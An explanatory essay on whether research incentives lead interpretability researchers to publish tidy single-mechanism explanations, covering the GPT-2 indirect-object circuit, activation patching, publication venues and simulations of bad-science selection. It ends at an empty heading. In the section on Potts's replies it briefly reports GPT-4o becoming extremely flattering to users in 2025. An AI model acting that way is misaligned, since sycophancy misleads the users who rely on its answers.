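# How research incentives shape which explanations of AI model behaviour get published

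## What interpretability researchers explain and how their explanations get published

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains how a trained model produces its outputs. It is needed because developers design only the training process, which sets the model's millions or billions of numerical weights. Nobody writes down the procedure that the finished model follows, and in most cases its developers do not know it. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for this procedure in the model's internal computation. Many of the field's best-known papers attribute a behaviour to a single group of components, a single direction in the model's internal state, or a single feature.

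Researchers disagree about why explanations of this kind are so common. Some blame incentives, saying that researchers look for and report tidy findings because conferences and funders reward them. Some think a young science ought to start with simple explanations. Others blame the methods, which may produce a neat answer even if the model doesn't contain one. Following the dispute requires a few technical terms, and one sentence about a shop can introduce most of them.

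### A model finishes a sentence

GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, continues the words "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", as a human reader would. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tried to find which parts of the model do this. They worked at Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, and the University of California, Berkeley. They chose the task partly because a simple procedure solves it: give the name that is not the subject of the last clause.

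GPT-2 small processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a long list of numbers. Twelve layers revise these lists one after another. Each layer has twelve attention heads, which move information between token positions, and a block of neurons, which transforms the information at each position. Heads and neurons are components of the model. A component's activation is the numbers it outputs for a given input, so activations change from sentence to sentence, while the model's weights stay fixed after training. After the last layer, the model gives each possible next token a score called a logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability. Wang and colleagues measured the logit difference, which is the right name's logit minus the wrong name's. It averaged 3.56 across 100,000 such sentences, and the right name scored higher in 99.3% of them.

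Their explanation has three steps. Some heads detect that "John" has already occurred. Other heads, called S-inhibition heads (S for subject), use that information to turn the attention of a final group, the name mover heads, away from "John". The name mover heads then copy the name they still attend to, "Mary", into the output. Counting the heads that support these steps, the full explanation includes 26 heads of seven types. Such a subset of components, together with the connections between them, is called a circuit.

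An explanation of this kind should allow predictions, and Wang and colleagues tested one. If the model relies on spotting the repeated name, a second mention of Mary should confuse it. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model preferred the wrong name in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%. An extra mention of John did not cause a similar rise. They conceded that someone could have found these examples without the circuit, with enough effort.

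Other papers explain behaviour with directions and features instead of heads. A direction is a particular pattern across many activations. A model might register that a text is French by how strongly its activations match one such pattern, with no single neuron devoted to French. A feature is a property that the model represents, and Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, follow the usual practice of defining it formally as a direction. Researchers use directions and features because individual neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, report the same problem with attention heads and conclude that neurons, heads and layers are not the natural units of a network. Many researchers therefore train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the model's activity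 as a few active items from a large learned dictionary of features. "One mechanism" therefore has no fixed size, since one feature may spread over hundreds of neurons and one head may do several jobs.

### How researchers test an explanation

The bluntest test is ablation, which means removing or overwriting a component's activity to see how the output changes. Setting the activity to zero is arbitrary, and the rest of the model may depend on the component's usual level, so Wang and colleagues substituted an average computed over sentences with three unrelated names. This average preserves the information that a name appears in a certain position, but not which name it is.

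Ablation disrupts everything a component does. Activation patching, in which researchers copy internal activity from one run of a model into another, isolates a single difference. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give a recipe that carries over to the shop sentence as follows:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and save the activations.
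2. Run it on a corrupted prompt that differs in one respect, "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", where the right answer is now "John".
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one component's activation with the saved one, and see how far the output moves back towards "Mary".

Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, write the resulting score as the metric after patching minus the metric before:

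$$\Delta_F(k) = F\big(M^{(k)}_{\text{patched}}(x_{\text{corr}})\big) - F\big(M(x_{\text{corr}})\big)$$

Here $M$ is the model, $x_{\text{corr}}$ the corrupted prompt, $k$ the patched component and $F$ the metric, for instance the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Suppose, using invented numbers, that $F$ is 3.5 on the clean prompt and −3.5 on the corrupted one. Patching head A raises it to −0.5, so head A scores −0.5 − (−3.5) = 3.0 out of a possible 7.0. Patching head B raises it only to −3.4, a score of 0.1. A researcher would keep A as a candidate for the circuit and drop B. Patching head C lowers the metric to −4.3, a score of −0.8, which means that the head pushes against the right answer. Wang and colleagues found such heads in the real model. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) recommends the logit difference as a metric partly because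 it can detect them.

The score depends on the corrupted prompt, the direction of patching and the metric, choices that a reader may never notice. Patching finds only the components that handle the difference between the two prompts, so changing the corrupted prompt can reveal different heads. Copying clean activity into the corrupted run tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying corrupted activity into the clean run tests whether it is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither result implies the other. Lan and colleagues add that changing the metric can change how the important components rank.

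Once researchers have a candidate circuit, they measure its faithfulness, which is how closely the circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour when everything else is ablated. The 26-head circuit's average logit difference was 0.46, or 13%, below the full model's 3.56, so the paper reports that the circuit achieves 87% of the model's performance.

### One mechanism or several

A single-mechanism explanation attributes a behaviour to one circuit, direction, feature or algorithm, while a multi-mechanism explanation attributes it to several mechanisms that act together, in turn, or as backups for one another.

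If two attention heads both copy "Mary" to the output and each supplies half of the logit difference, ablating either one halves the difference, which makes it easy to see that both contribute. But if the second head does nothing until the first one fails, ablating the first barely changes the output, because the second replaces it, and ablating the second changes nothing. A researcher who tests heads one at a time could decide that neither matters. If the researcher instead copies each head's activations from a clean run into a corrupted one, the first head alone restores the answer and the second has no effect, so the researcher may well stop there, having found only one of the two mechanisms.

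GPT-2 small has both arrangements. Its S-inhibition heads carry two signals, one for which name occurred twice and one for its position, and the model uses both. Surprisingly, when Wang and colleagues ablated all the name mover heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because backup heads took over the copying. Backups rarely compensate fully, though. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which backups made up about 70% of the lost contribution, leaving a drop that a careful experimenter could detect.

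Faithfulness alone cannot expose a missing backup. Wang and colleagues give the example of a model with two identical circuits, either of which is enough to produce the answer: a paper that described only one of them would get full marks. Their own data make the point too. A simpler circuit, without the backups and the heads that push the wrong way, missed the full model's score by only 0.1, which they call comparable to the 26-head version. They therefore also tested completeness, by removing the same parts from the circuit and from the whole model and checking that the two still matched. (Where the evidence fits more than one explanation, researchers say that the explanation is not identifiable.)

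The paper's abstract presents the name circuit as one circuit for one task, but the body openly describes a collection of overlapping and redundant parts. Whether this is a single-mechanism explanation depends largely on what a reader means by a "clean" result, and "clean" has at least three meanings in this debate.

A clean explanation can mean one with few parts, but even this kind of cleanness depends on the unit of counting. The name circuit uses 26 of the model's 144 heads, which is nearly a fifth. The paper reports 1.1% because it counts each head separately at each token position.

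"Clean" can mean that an explanation has *no exceptions*, so it covers the whole behaviour and nothing in the model works against that behaviour. The name circuit is not clean in this sense. It leaves the 13% gap, some heads work against the correct answer, and the paper does not explain the blocks of neurons, although the model cannot do the task when all the blocks after the first layer are removed.

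The indirect object identification circuit in GPT-2 small finds the names in a sentence, drops the one that occurs twice and outputs the one that is left. Few results in the field are easier to describe, and retelling simplifies them further. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which still uses the task to study GPT-2 small, describes the circuit in its background section as name mover heads that get the right answer and S-inhibition heads that suppress the wrong one. This leaves out five of the seven types of head, including the backups. Nothing in the summary is false, and a background section has little room for more, but a reader who saw only this summary would think the circuit much tidier than its discoverers did.

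Anyone who claims that incentives favour clean explanations needs to specify which meaning of "clean" they intend, because each calls for a different judgement. An explanation with few parts is correct if the model really does use few parts. Leaving out exceptions suggests poor reporting if the researchers saw them, and thin testing if they never looked. An explanation that is easy to follow may just be well written.

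### Where the explanations appear

The formal route to publication is a peer-reviewed conference, since machine learning relies more on conferences than on journals. The general conferences include the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and NeurIPS, and the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) runs the main ones on language processing. Reviewers recommend accepting or rejecting each submission. ICML describes submissions to its main track as emphasising "original research and novel results".

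Workshops attached to these conferences are smaller, and their rules vary. Archival workshops print papers in permanent proceedings, after which authors cannot publish them elsewhere, while non-archival workshops let authors submit the same work to another venue. BlackboxNLP, the long-running workshop on interpreting language models, accepts both archival and non-archival work. BlackboxNLP (2025) received 99 submissions and accepted 28 full papers, 26 non-archival abstracts and three papers from a shared competition. For 2026, BlackboxNLP's *Call for Papers* adds a track for reproducing established results, work it describes as "typically challenging to publish".

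Mechanistic interpretability researchers have had their own workshop since 2024. The forum post *Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop Happening at ICML 2024* welcomed the first one as a sign of academic legitimacy and invited negative results as well as other work. *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, by Lee and Arcuschin Moreno, reports that over 600 people attended the second, at NeurIPS 2025. The organisers' notice for the third, *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026* (2026), invited work at any stage, including papers that ICML had already accepted. Workshop review can be lighter than conference review. For example, the 2025 workshop Actionable Interpretability used double-blind review but gave authors no chance to reply to criticism.

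Much of the field's work reached its readers without peer review. Laboratories post findings on their own sites and decide what appears there. The term "mechanistic interpretability" comes from the Circuits thread, a series of online articles by OpenAI researchers that began in 2020. Its successor, the Transformer Circuits thread, carries the reports of the AI company Anthropic. Preprint servers let researchers publish a manuscript before review or without it. According to *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), most mechanistic research until mid-2023 circulated on forums such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, in chat groups, or at invitation-only workshops. The name circuit was among the early exceptions that went on to an academic conference.

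This makes the literature hard to count. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka searched the Web of Science database for "mechanistic interpretability" and found 23 publications from 2024, against 1,963 for "explainable artificial intelligence". The search missed papers that do not use the label, as well as work on blogs and forums, which the database does not index. Publication bias occurs when what a result shows affects whether it gets published. Measuring it requires some record of both the results researchers obtain and those they publish, and here even the published results are scattered. Lan and colleagues observe that criticisms, replications and small counter-results are often in social media threads, chat servers and private correspondence, where outsiders rarely find them and some may disappear.

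### Two communities and their funders

The different venues serve two groups of researchers with different histories. Saphra and Wiegreffe trace the older group to about 2016, when specialists in language processing began to analyse what neural networks had learned about grammar. This group held the first BlackboxNLP workshop in 2018 and gained its own track at the ACL conference in 2020. It often used probes, which are small classifiers trained to detect a property in a model's activations. Without careful design, many probes appeared to extract more information from random representations than from trained ones, and critics pressed for proper baselines.

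The newer group began with image models. Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, introduced the word "mechanistic" to distinguish the study of circuits from the dominant method in computer vision, which highlighted the pixels that mattered most to a decision. In 2021 the Circuits work turned to language models, which the older group was already studying. Many who followed came from outside language processing, or from outside machine learning altogether, and worried that advanced AI could threaten human survival. Some of them argued against publishing at all because they feared it would speed up dangerous capabilities. So at least some results went unpublished for reasons unrelated to how neat they were.

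When the newcomers began submitting to academic conferences, the older group complained that they were reinventing known tools and ignoring years of earlier papers. For example, a popular 2022 guide to the field credited activation patching to a paper from that year, although two other teams had applied it to neural networks in 2020. The quarrel has since softened, and many language-processing researchers now call their own work mechanistic. Saphra and Wiegreffe give a reason: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients." Their claim is about how incentives affect what researchers call their work, not what they find. The word "mechanistic" is now used so loosely that it can mean the study of causal mechanisms, any look inside a model, anything the newer community produces, or all of interpretability.

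This history rests largely on the account of Saphra and Wiegreffe, whose own earlier papers belong to the language-processing side. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka tell much the same story, but they cite Saphra and Wiegreffe for it. Saphra and Wiegreffe also say that the newer group prefers general machine learning conferences and its own workshops to specialist language-processing meetings. This is easier to check, and leading figures on both sides accept it. Reviewers who remember what happened with probes may therefore never see a given claim about a circuit.

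AI companies such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind, start-ups such as Goodfire, universities and non-profit laboratories employ interpretability researchers. Philanthropies also fund the work through grants. They include Open Philanthropy, the Future of Life Institute and other funders that Saphra and Wiegreffe associate with effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct giving to where it does the most good. Training programmes, above all the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars program (MATS), bring in newcomers from other fields. Funders can also commission reviews of the field. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, assembled the review by Sharkey and colleagues for the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences, with co-authors from companies, non-profits and universities.

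## The case that publishing and funding reward clean explanations

Like researchers in other fields, interpretability researchers compete for conference places, jobs and grants. People who blame incentives for the field's tidy explanations think that a paper describing one neat mechanism does better in this competition than a paper describing many tangled ones. Their argument is pieced together from different people's complaints about other things, such as weak testing, impractical research or the state of psychology, so its strength depends on the reasoning that connects them.

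### Picking one circuit out of many

In a 2023 series of blog posts on interpretability for engineers, Stephen Casper, then a doctoral student at MIT, accused the early Circuits articles on image models of picking out a few subnetworks that looked meaningful and presenting them as coherent circuits. A neural network contains an enormous number of subnetworks, or subsets of its neurons and weights, and Casper said the articles made no correction for the number of candidates. He discussed the series on a podcast with Filan (2023).

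The correction he had in mind is standard in statistics. Suppose a test wrongly passes 5% of meaningless candidates. Someone who tries one meaningless candidate has a 5% chance of being fooled. For someone who tries $n$ of them, if the results are independent, the chance of at least one false find is

$$1 - 0.95^{\,n}$$

which comes to 64% for 20 candidates and over 99% for 100. The person who tried 100 will have about five false finds to choose from. The usual remedy is to demand stronger evidence as the number of tries grows, for instance by passing only 0.05% of meaningless candidates when there are 100 of them. Readers can apply this remedy themselves, but only if the researchers say how many candidates they tried. Even GPT-2 small, with its 144 attention heads, has more than $10^{43}$ possible subsets of heads. Nobody tests them one by one, but any search for a circuit is a choice among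 them.

Circuit papers seldom rely on a single pass-or-fail test, so these figures illustrate the danger but do not measure it. Later tests also give some protection, since a subset that looked good by luck should fail when researchers ablate it on new sentences. Casper accepted this. He praised the ablation tests of Wang and colleagues, and thought the papers he criticised made fairly compelling cases for their hypotheses. He objected that readers could not see the selection. He also objected that researchers studied simple tasks without explaining why they had picked them, and he suspected that this sometimes amounted to p-hacking, which means trying one analysis after another until something publishable turns up.

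Casper blamed this more on a lack of engineering rigour than on incentives. He told Filan that the shortage of reliable tools was "kind of okay" in a field that was still growing, which is close to the view that simple explanations are sound early science. But he also argued that when researchers judge an explanation by whether it makes sense to them, they steer the field towards methods that explain simple mechanisms, because people grasp those readily. Researchers who use that standard can easily prefer a neat but wrong explanation to a correct account of a messy mechanism.

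### What reviewers have to go on

The position paper *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez et al., 2026) argues that the field's incentives are misaligned because conferences can accept a paper purely for the novelty of its method, regardless of whether anyone can use it. Researchers who do demonstrate a use may be told that their work is "merely engineering". Authors who want an acceptance therefore have little reason to test a finding against a practical problem. Such a test could show that the finding was an artefact of the analysis, which peer review may not catch.

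Other parts of machine learning also favour novelty, as Orgad and colleagues concede, but they have benchmarks. A new image classifier has to beat earlier ones on a shared test, and a bad idea usually scores poorly. Interpretability, in their words, "lacks clear signals of success". They cite MIB, a 2025 benchmark that compares methods of locating circuits, and AxBench, also from 2025, on which prompting and further training often beat interpretability methods at steering a model's output. But they still describe the field as lacking agreed standards.

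As a small check of what gets through review, Casper had earlier looked up every paper accepted at NeurIPS 2021 with "interpretability" in its title. He found four, and in his judgement none of them tested its method in a way that an engineer would find compelling. Four papers judged by one person are weak evidence, but he chose the selection rule to avoid hand-picking bad examples.

Orgad and colleagues also report that 21.8% of the papers submitted to the 2025 workshop on Actionable Interpretability were flagged by at least one reviewer as insufficiently actionable. This figure measures practical use and has no bearing on cleanness, so it does not prove that incentives distort the field's explanations. An untidy account with five interacting mechanisms might help an engineer repair a model more than an elegant account of a single circuit would. The figure is also only a rough measure of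 practical use, because one reviewer's objection was enough for a paper to count, and reviewers at a workshop on this theme had good reason to look for this fault. But authors who submitted to the workshop presumably thought their work was useful, so the share could be higher elsewhere.

The argument needs another step to get from novelty to cleanness, which Orgad and colleagues do not take. If reviewers need not ask whether a finding is useful, and have no benchmark to check whether it is correct, they must choose between submissions by novelty and by how convincing they find the explanation. One circuit with a good diagram is easier to follow, check and remember than four overlapping mechanisms whose contributions change with the prompt. This step is plausible, but it is a claim about how reviewers behave, which researchers can test by experiment.

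There is also some evidence that mechanistic work does better than its critics suggest. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) repeats Leavitt and Morcos's 2020 complaint that parts of the interpretability literature put building intuition ahead of stating falsifiable hypotheses. But it largely exempts causal and mechanistic studies, which more often state hypotheses that are at least weakly falsifiable. For example, ablating certain attention heads can refute the claim that they copy a name. The explanation is clean only if no other heads matter, though, and that claim is much harder to test.

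### How weak methods spread without cheating

Psychologists have already had this argument. In *Science or Art?* (2012), Giner-Sorolla traced their field's false positives and failed replications to too many studies competing for too few places in journals. As well as sound methods and a meaningful theory, an article needed results that appeared to support its hypothesis perfectly, so psychologists had to "master the art of presenting perfect-looking results just to survive". He thought these aesthetic criteria, as he called them, distorted statistical analyses, encouraged authors to be dishonest about how their results related to their hypotheses, and discouraged replication.

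In interpretability, the nearest equivalent of a perfect-looking result is a clean explanation, meaning one without exceptions. A researcher whose circuit contains heads that push towards the wrong answer is in much the same position as a psychologist with three successful experiments and one failure, and each may be tempted to leave out the awkward part. The publication bottleneck is less similar, because a psychologist rejected by journals had few other outlets, whereas an interpretability researcher can immediately post the full results on a forum, including the exceptions. Giner-Sorolla wanted to ease the bottleneck by rewarding broader ways of sharing information. Interpretability has the outlets, but it is less clear that hiring committees and funders give a forum post as much credit as a conference paper.

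The psychologists in this account know that they are polishing, but *The natural selection of bad science* (Smaldino and McElreath, 2016) argues that methods can deteriorate with "no conscious strategizing", even if every scientist is honest and nobody responds to incentives. Research methods vary, and some yield more publications. The people who publish more get the jobs and train the next generation, who copy their methods.

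They tested the logic with a simulation of 100 laboratories. Each laboratory has a power $W$, the probability that it detects an effect that is really there, and an effort $e$ between 1 and 100, which stands for the care it takes. Its false-positive rate, the probability that it "detects" an effect that is absent, is

$$\alpha = \frac{W}{1 + (1 - W)\,e}$$

so more effort means fewer false positives. Effort also takes time. In each round, a laboratory starts a new study with probability

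$$h(e) = 1 - 0.2\,\log_{10} e$$

One new hypothesis in ten is true. Positive results on new hypotheses always get published and negative ones never do.

Under these formulas, a laboratory that takes less care publishes more. At the starting values, $W = 0.8$ and $e = 75$, the false-positive rate is $0.8/16 = 0.05$. Of 100 new hypotheses, ten are true and yield 8 positive results, while the 90 false ones yield 4.5, so 36% of the positive results are wrong. A laboratory that makes the minimum effort, $e = 1$, has a false-positive rate of 0.67. It gets the same 8 true positives but 60 false ones, so 88% of its positive results are wrong. It also starts a study in every round, while the careful laboratory starts one in about 63% of rounds. As a result, the careless laboratory publishes almost nine times as many papers.

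In Smaldino and McElreath's simulation, an old laboratory closes after each round, and a new one copies the methods of the most successful of ten laboratories drawn at random, with occasional small changes. Over a million rounds, effort collapsed and false discoveries multiplied. Effort still fell to its minimum, though more slowly, when half of all studies were replications and a laboratory whose finding failed to replicate lost 100 times what it had gained from that finding.

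In *Replication of the natural selection of bad science*, Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues (2023) report that an independent rebuild of the model led to the same conclusion. The rebuild also exposed a coding error in the original program, which meant that a laboratory's own tendency to replicate had no effect on what it did. Once Kohrt corrected this, laboratories went through a period of doing almost nothing but replications. The replications were careless because the model guaranteed their publication whatever the result. Once effort had fallen far enough, careless new research was rewarded even more.

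A simulation can show that an argument is coherent, but not that the process it describes happens in practice. For evidence from real science, Smaldino and McElreath compiled 44 reviews of statistical power in the social and behavioural sciences, covering papers published between 1960 and 2011. The average power to detect a small effect was only 0.24, and it had not risen over that period. Methodologists had been urging their colleagues to do better since 1962, so ignorance is a poor explanation for the lack of improvement.

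How far this model applies to interpretability depends on whether the field meets its conditions. A follow-up by Smaldino, Turner and Contreras Kallens (2019), *Open science and modified funding lotteries*, reduces these to a bottleneck in hiring and promotion and a link between passing it and some exploitable measure of output. Academic interpretability very probably meets both, and funders who judge applicants by their publications add to the pressure. Newcomers also learn their methods from mentors, as the model requires. But the field is young and has had few academic generations, and company researchers' careers may not depend on how many papers they publish (though companies may have other motives for wanting a tidy story). Above all, the model assumes that positive results are easier to publish, so applying it to interpretability requires first showing that clean results are easier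 to publish too.

### Where pressure can act in a project

Casper complained that researchers chose to study tasks whose solution a person could easily guess. Orgad and colleagues add that many mechanistic studies of language models examine the prediction of a single next token, whereas people use these models to write long passages. Starting with an easy task, as Wang and colleagues did, is reasonable, but the share of clean results among such tasks is a misleading guide to what models are generally like. If a team spends a week on each of five behaviours and then continues with only the one that looks most promising, readers of the eventual paper never learn about the other four.

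The team then chooses its prompts and its metric. With four reasonable ways to corrupt the prompt, two directions of patching and three metrics, it has 24 possible analyses, each of which it could defend to a reviewer. If the results disagree, the team has to choose which to feature, and a reward for tidiness may influence that choice without anyone being dishonest. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a survey of open problems in that field, warns that many interpretability findings rest on small sets of examples or on qualitative judgement, so the explanation may fit only the inputs the researchers happened to study. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), which examines small language models, notes that if nobody fixed a pass mark beforehand, a claim that falls short can be "silently re-scoped to a weaker form", and a sceptical reader cannot tell a real mechanism from a story fitted to noise.

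Incentives may most strongly affect when researchers stop looking. A team whose first patching experiment points to a single attention head could write the paper now, or it could spend another month searching for backups, rephrasing the prompts and repeating the analysis on a second model. If the extra work confirms the result, the paper gets slightly better, but if it doesn't, the team loses its main finding. A team whose first result is messy has the opposite incentive and will keep going until it finds something cleaner. Across many such projects, clean first results receive less scrutiny than messy ones.

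The literature looks roughly as one would expect if this happened often. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026), a position paper calling for research on how models develop during training, points out that researchers who identify a circuit in GPT-2 small typically do not know whether it also exists in the larger GPT-2 medium, or in a copy trained from a different random starting point. But shortages of time and computing power could leave the same gap, so the gap is weak evidence about motives.

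Paper titles have to simplify, and readers would not have wanted Wang and colleagues to list their circuit's exceptions in the title. But many people read only the title and abstract, so pressure to simplify them affects what people believe about a body of research without changing its results.

Finally, some results never become papers. Smaldino and McElreath cite evidence that many scientists do not submit their results when their hypotheses fail. An interpretability researcher who cannot find a circuit has another reason not to submit, because a reviewer could fairly object that the paper does not establish whether the behaviour has no single mechanism or the researcher used the wrong tool or gave up too soon. Researchers who repeat other people's studies also complain that they get little reward for it. Nobody keeps a list of abandoned circuit searches, so this stage, where a publication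 filter might have the most effect, is also the hardest to observe.

### A filter in numbers

A hypothetical example helps to show what a publication filter can and can't do. Suppose that researchers study 100 behaviours, of which 30 have one mechanism and 70 have several. Their methods give a clean, single-mechanism result for 80% of the 30, which makes 24 correct clean results, and for 30% of the 70, which makes 21 incorrect ones. The researchers therefore have 45 clean results and 55 mixed ones.

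Now suppose that 60% of the clean results reach publication but only 20% of the mixed ones. That gives 27 clean papers and 11 mixed papers. Of the 38 published papers, 71% are clean. More generally, if $c$ is the clean share of the results obtained and a clean result is $r$ times as likely to appear as a mixed one, the clean share of the published papers is

$$\frac{r\,c}{r\,c + (1 - c)}$$

Here $c = 0.45$ and $r = 3$, which gives $1.35/1.90 = 0.71$.

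A reader of this literature would conclude that about 71% of behaviours have a single mechanism, when the true figure is 30%. Fallible methods raise the figure to 45%, and the publication filter raises it to 71%.

The filter does not, however, change how reliable any particular clean paper is. Of the 45 clean results, 21 (47%) are wrong, and publishing a random 60% of them leaves that share unchanged, because the filter favours clean results whether or not they are correct. The errors come entirely from the methods. If reviewers could recognise some of the errors, and let through 70% of the correct clean results but only 50% of the wrong ones, the wrong share of the published clean papers would fall to 38%. In this example, ending publication bias would therefore give readers a truer picture of how common single mechanisms are, but they would have just as much reason to doubt any clean circuit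 they read about.

Nor can anyone infer a filter from the published share alone. The same 71% could arise with no filter at all, either because the methods are worse than supposed or because single mechanisms really are common among the behaviours that researchers study:

| Invented scenario | Behaviours with one mechanism, out of 100 | Other behaviours that wrongly get a clean result | Chance of publication | Clean share of published papers | Clean papers that are wrong |
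|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publication filter | 30 | 30% | 60% if clean, 20% if mixed | 71% | 47% |
| Poor methods | 30 | 67% | Same for all | 71% | 66% |
| Simple mechanisms common | 82 | 30% | Same for all | 71% | 8% |

Counting clean papers would not distinguish these situations, even though most of the clean papers are wrong in the second and nearly all are right in the third. Distinguishing them requires other evidence, such as how reviewers treat clean and mixed versions of the same study, or how often clean explanations hold up when other researchers recheck them.

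The example so far treats the methods' error rate as fixed, but incentives could raise it too. A model might recall the answers to one-digit sums but work out longer sums by a separate procedure. To save time, a researcher might test it only on one-digit sums and so find only the first mechanism. That finding would be right for those prompts but wrong as an account of how the model adds.

Suppose that rewards for clean results lead researchers to narrow their prompts until they wrongly get a clean result for 50% of the 70 multi-mechanism behaviours instead of 30%. They now have 35 wrong clean results and 24 correct ones, so 59% of their clean results are wrong. If 60% of clean results and 20% of the others are published, as before, the 100 studies yield about 44 papers instead of 38, and 81% of those papers report clean results. These researchers have published more from the same number of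 studies, so by the logic of Smaldino and McElreath their habits should spread. Someone who compared the published results with the unpublished ones would find the same publication rates as before and would attribute the extra errors to poor methods, although the incentives had caused them.

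## The case that simple explanations are sound early science

A researcher who tests a model only on one-digit sums may be taking a short cut to a clean result, or may be following the ordinary scientific advice to start with a problem small enough to solve. Defenders of simple explanations can argue that a young science should begin with easy cases, that any useful explanation leaves things out, or that some behaviours do depend on only a few parts of the model. These are separate arguments, and each supports a narrower conclusion than people sometimes draw from it.

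### Potts's replies to sceptics

Some of the defence concerns interpretability as a whole, whether or not its explanations are clean. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), Christopher Potts, who studies language and AI at Stanford University, answered six objections he often hears. He wrote the essay for a meeting of researchers that Goodfire and Anthropic organised in August 2025.

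Some sceptics think that nobody can understand networks this complex, or that a faithful explanation would itself be too complex to use. Potts replies that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they should be easier to understand than living things, and biologists have not given up on those. But people built only the training process, not the procedure it produced, so networks may be more like living things than he suggests. Biologists have also had to accept many explanations that are far from simple.

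Other sceptics see AI as engineering, which advances by results and can do without much theory. Potts compares them to epidemiologists who say they don't need genetics. Some people also call interpretability "merely analysis". Potts answers that its best techniques can directly improve models, and that anyone who excludes this step has defined the field too narrowly.

Potts also rejects the charge that the work has produced nothing. Researchers found induction heads, which are attention heads that continue a pattern from earlier in the text, and this led to better versions of a rival type of language model. A related objection draws on Rich Sutton's claim in "The Bitter Lesson" that simple systems, scaled up, beat systems built on human knowledge. Potts points out that careful study of how models represent word order led to methods that scale better and helped models handle much longer texts.

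Potts largely concedes the sixth objection, that interpretability is not making AI safer. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely flattering in 2025, people noticed this from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the model's later training and standing instructions. As far as the public knows, circuit analysis played no part. Potts wrote that he still had no success story to cite. Orgad and colleagues have since cited a possible one, Anthropic's analysis of internal activations during a 2025 safety audit of its Claude model.

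These six replies are good reasons to be patient with the field, but someone could accept them all and still think the typical circuit paper is too neat. Potts himself asks researchers to study problems that matter and not "only toy problems". Defending simple explanations in particular requires other arguments.

### Starting with easy cases

In *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, a note Anthropic published in March 2024, Olah and Jermyn explain why a young field might need to work differently from an old one. They observe that sciences often start with qualitative observations and only later become quantitative. Biologists had to discover cells before anyone could count white blood cells in cancer research. In a mature field, an experiment can test one known hypothesis against another, and a single number may be enough to decide between them. Interpretability researchers often don't yet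 know which hypotheses to consider, and a single number is little help in finding them.

A metric can mislead researchers if it doesn't track the property it is meant to measure, and measuring it more carefully doesn't help. Olah and Jermyn describe papers that define a metric, claim that it tracks some property of interest, and then measure it very rigorously. They call this a kind of "Cargo-Cult Science", Richard Feynman's phrase for work that has the outward form of science but not the substance. When their own team tried a new way of training a dictionary of features, the summary statistics looked promising. The team had to inspect the features themselves to discover that the statistics were misleading.

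Faithfulness carries the same danger, since a circuit can score perfectly on it while missing a second mechanism. Olah and Jermyn also think summary statistics are popular partly because they are defensible, since a researcher who presents data in a familiar format seems at worst to be doing ordinary science. If so, some of the pressure on authors is to report respectable numbers rather than to tell neat stories.

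To judge whether a finding without statistics is real, Olah and Jermyn look for what they call the signal of structure, a pattern too intricate for chance or the instrument to have produced. Examples include Robert Hooke's drawings of cells under a microscope and the pattern of weights between curve-detecting neurons in the early Circuits articles. Casper criticised those articles for selecting a few subnetworks from very many. Olah and Jermyn say that such patterns hold up even if a researcher cherry-picked them, just as Hooke's cells would be real even if he had looked at hundreds of dull specimens first.

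Arithmetic supports Olah and Jermyn up to a point. If chance produced a pattern this intricate in one subnetwork out of $10^{12}$, a search through a million subnetworks would have about a one-in-a-million chance of finding one. But the structure may have some other source. Olah and Jermyn admit that it is "exceedingly easy to fool oneself" with qualitative research, and they warn that certain images meant to show what a network attends to look structured mainly because the original photograph does. A striking pattern also doesn't show whether it is the whole mechanism or one of several.

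*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* starts from the same worry but proposes a different remedy: researchers should test their insights on objective tasks chosen to stand in for problems that matter. *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) replies with the example of Galileo, who pointed his telescope at the sky when its obvious use was to spot distant ships. A reader objected that Galileo had hoped to help answer the great questions of his time. Bau agreed and added a passage about the dispute over whether the Earth goes round the Sun. The example therefore supports research without an immediate use, but it gives no special support to research on easy questions.

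The field's youth is a good reason to choose simple cases. Wang and colleagues could hardly have checked their account of the name task so closely if they had started with a behaviour whose solution nobody could guess. But the field's youth doesn't justify generalising from those cases to other behaviours, prompts or models. Physicists were right to work out the hydrogen atom first, but Bohr's model of hydrogen, which has one electron, failed for helium, which has two.

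In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku with attribution graphs, which are diagrams of how features influence one another as the model produces a particular answer. The graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They describe their published examples as success cases and a biased sample, and claim only that the mechanisms operate in certain contexts. Even if every prompt in that quarter had a single mechanism, the share among all the prompts could be anywhere from about 25% to 100%, because the others may have tangled mechanisms or single mechanisms that the tool can't detect.

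Orgad and colleagues similarly value simplified tasks as controlled testbeds but warn that the insights may not transfer. They also accept that the field is at an early stage, since its objects of study took their current form only in the past five years. That excuse weakens as the field matures, so it applied better to the name circuit in 2022 than it would to a similar paper now.

### Leaving things out

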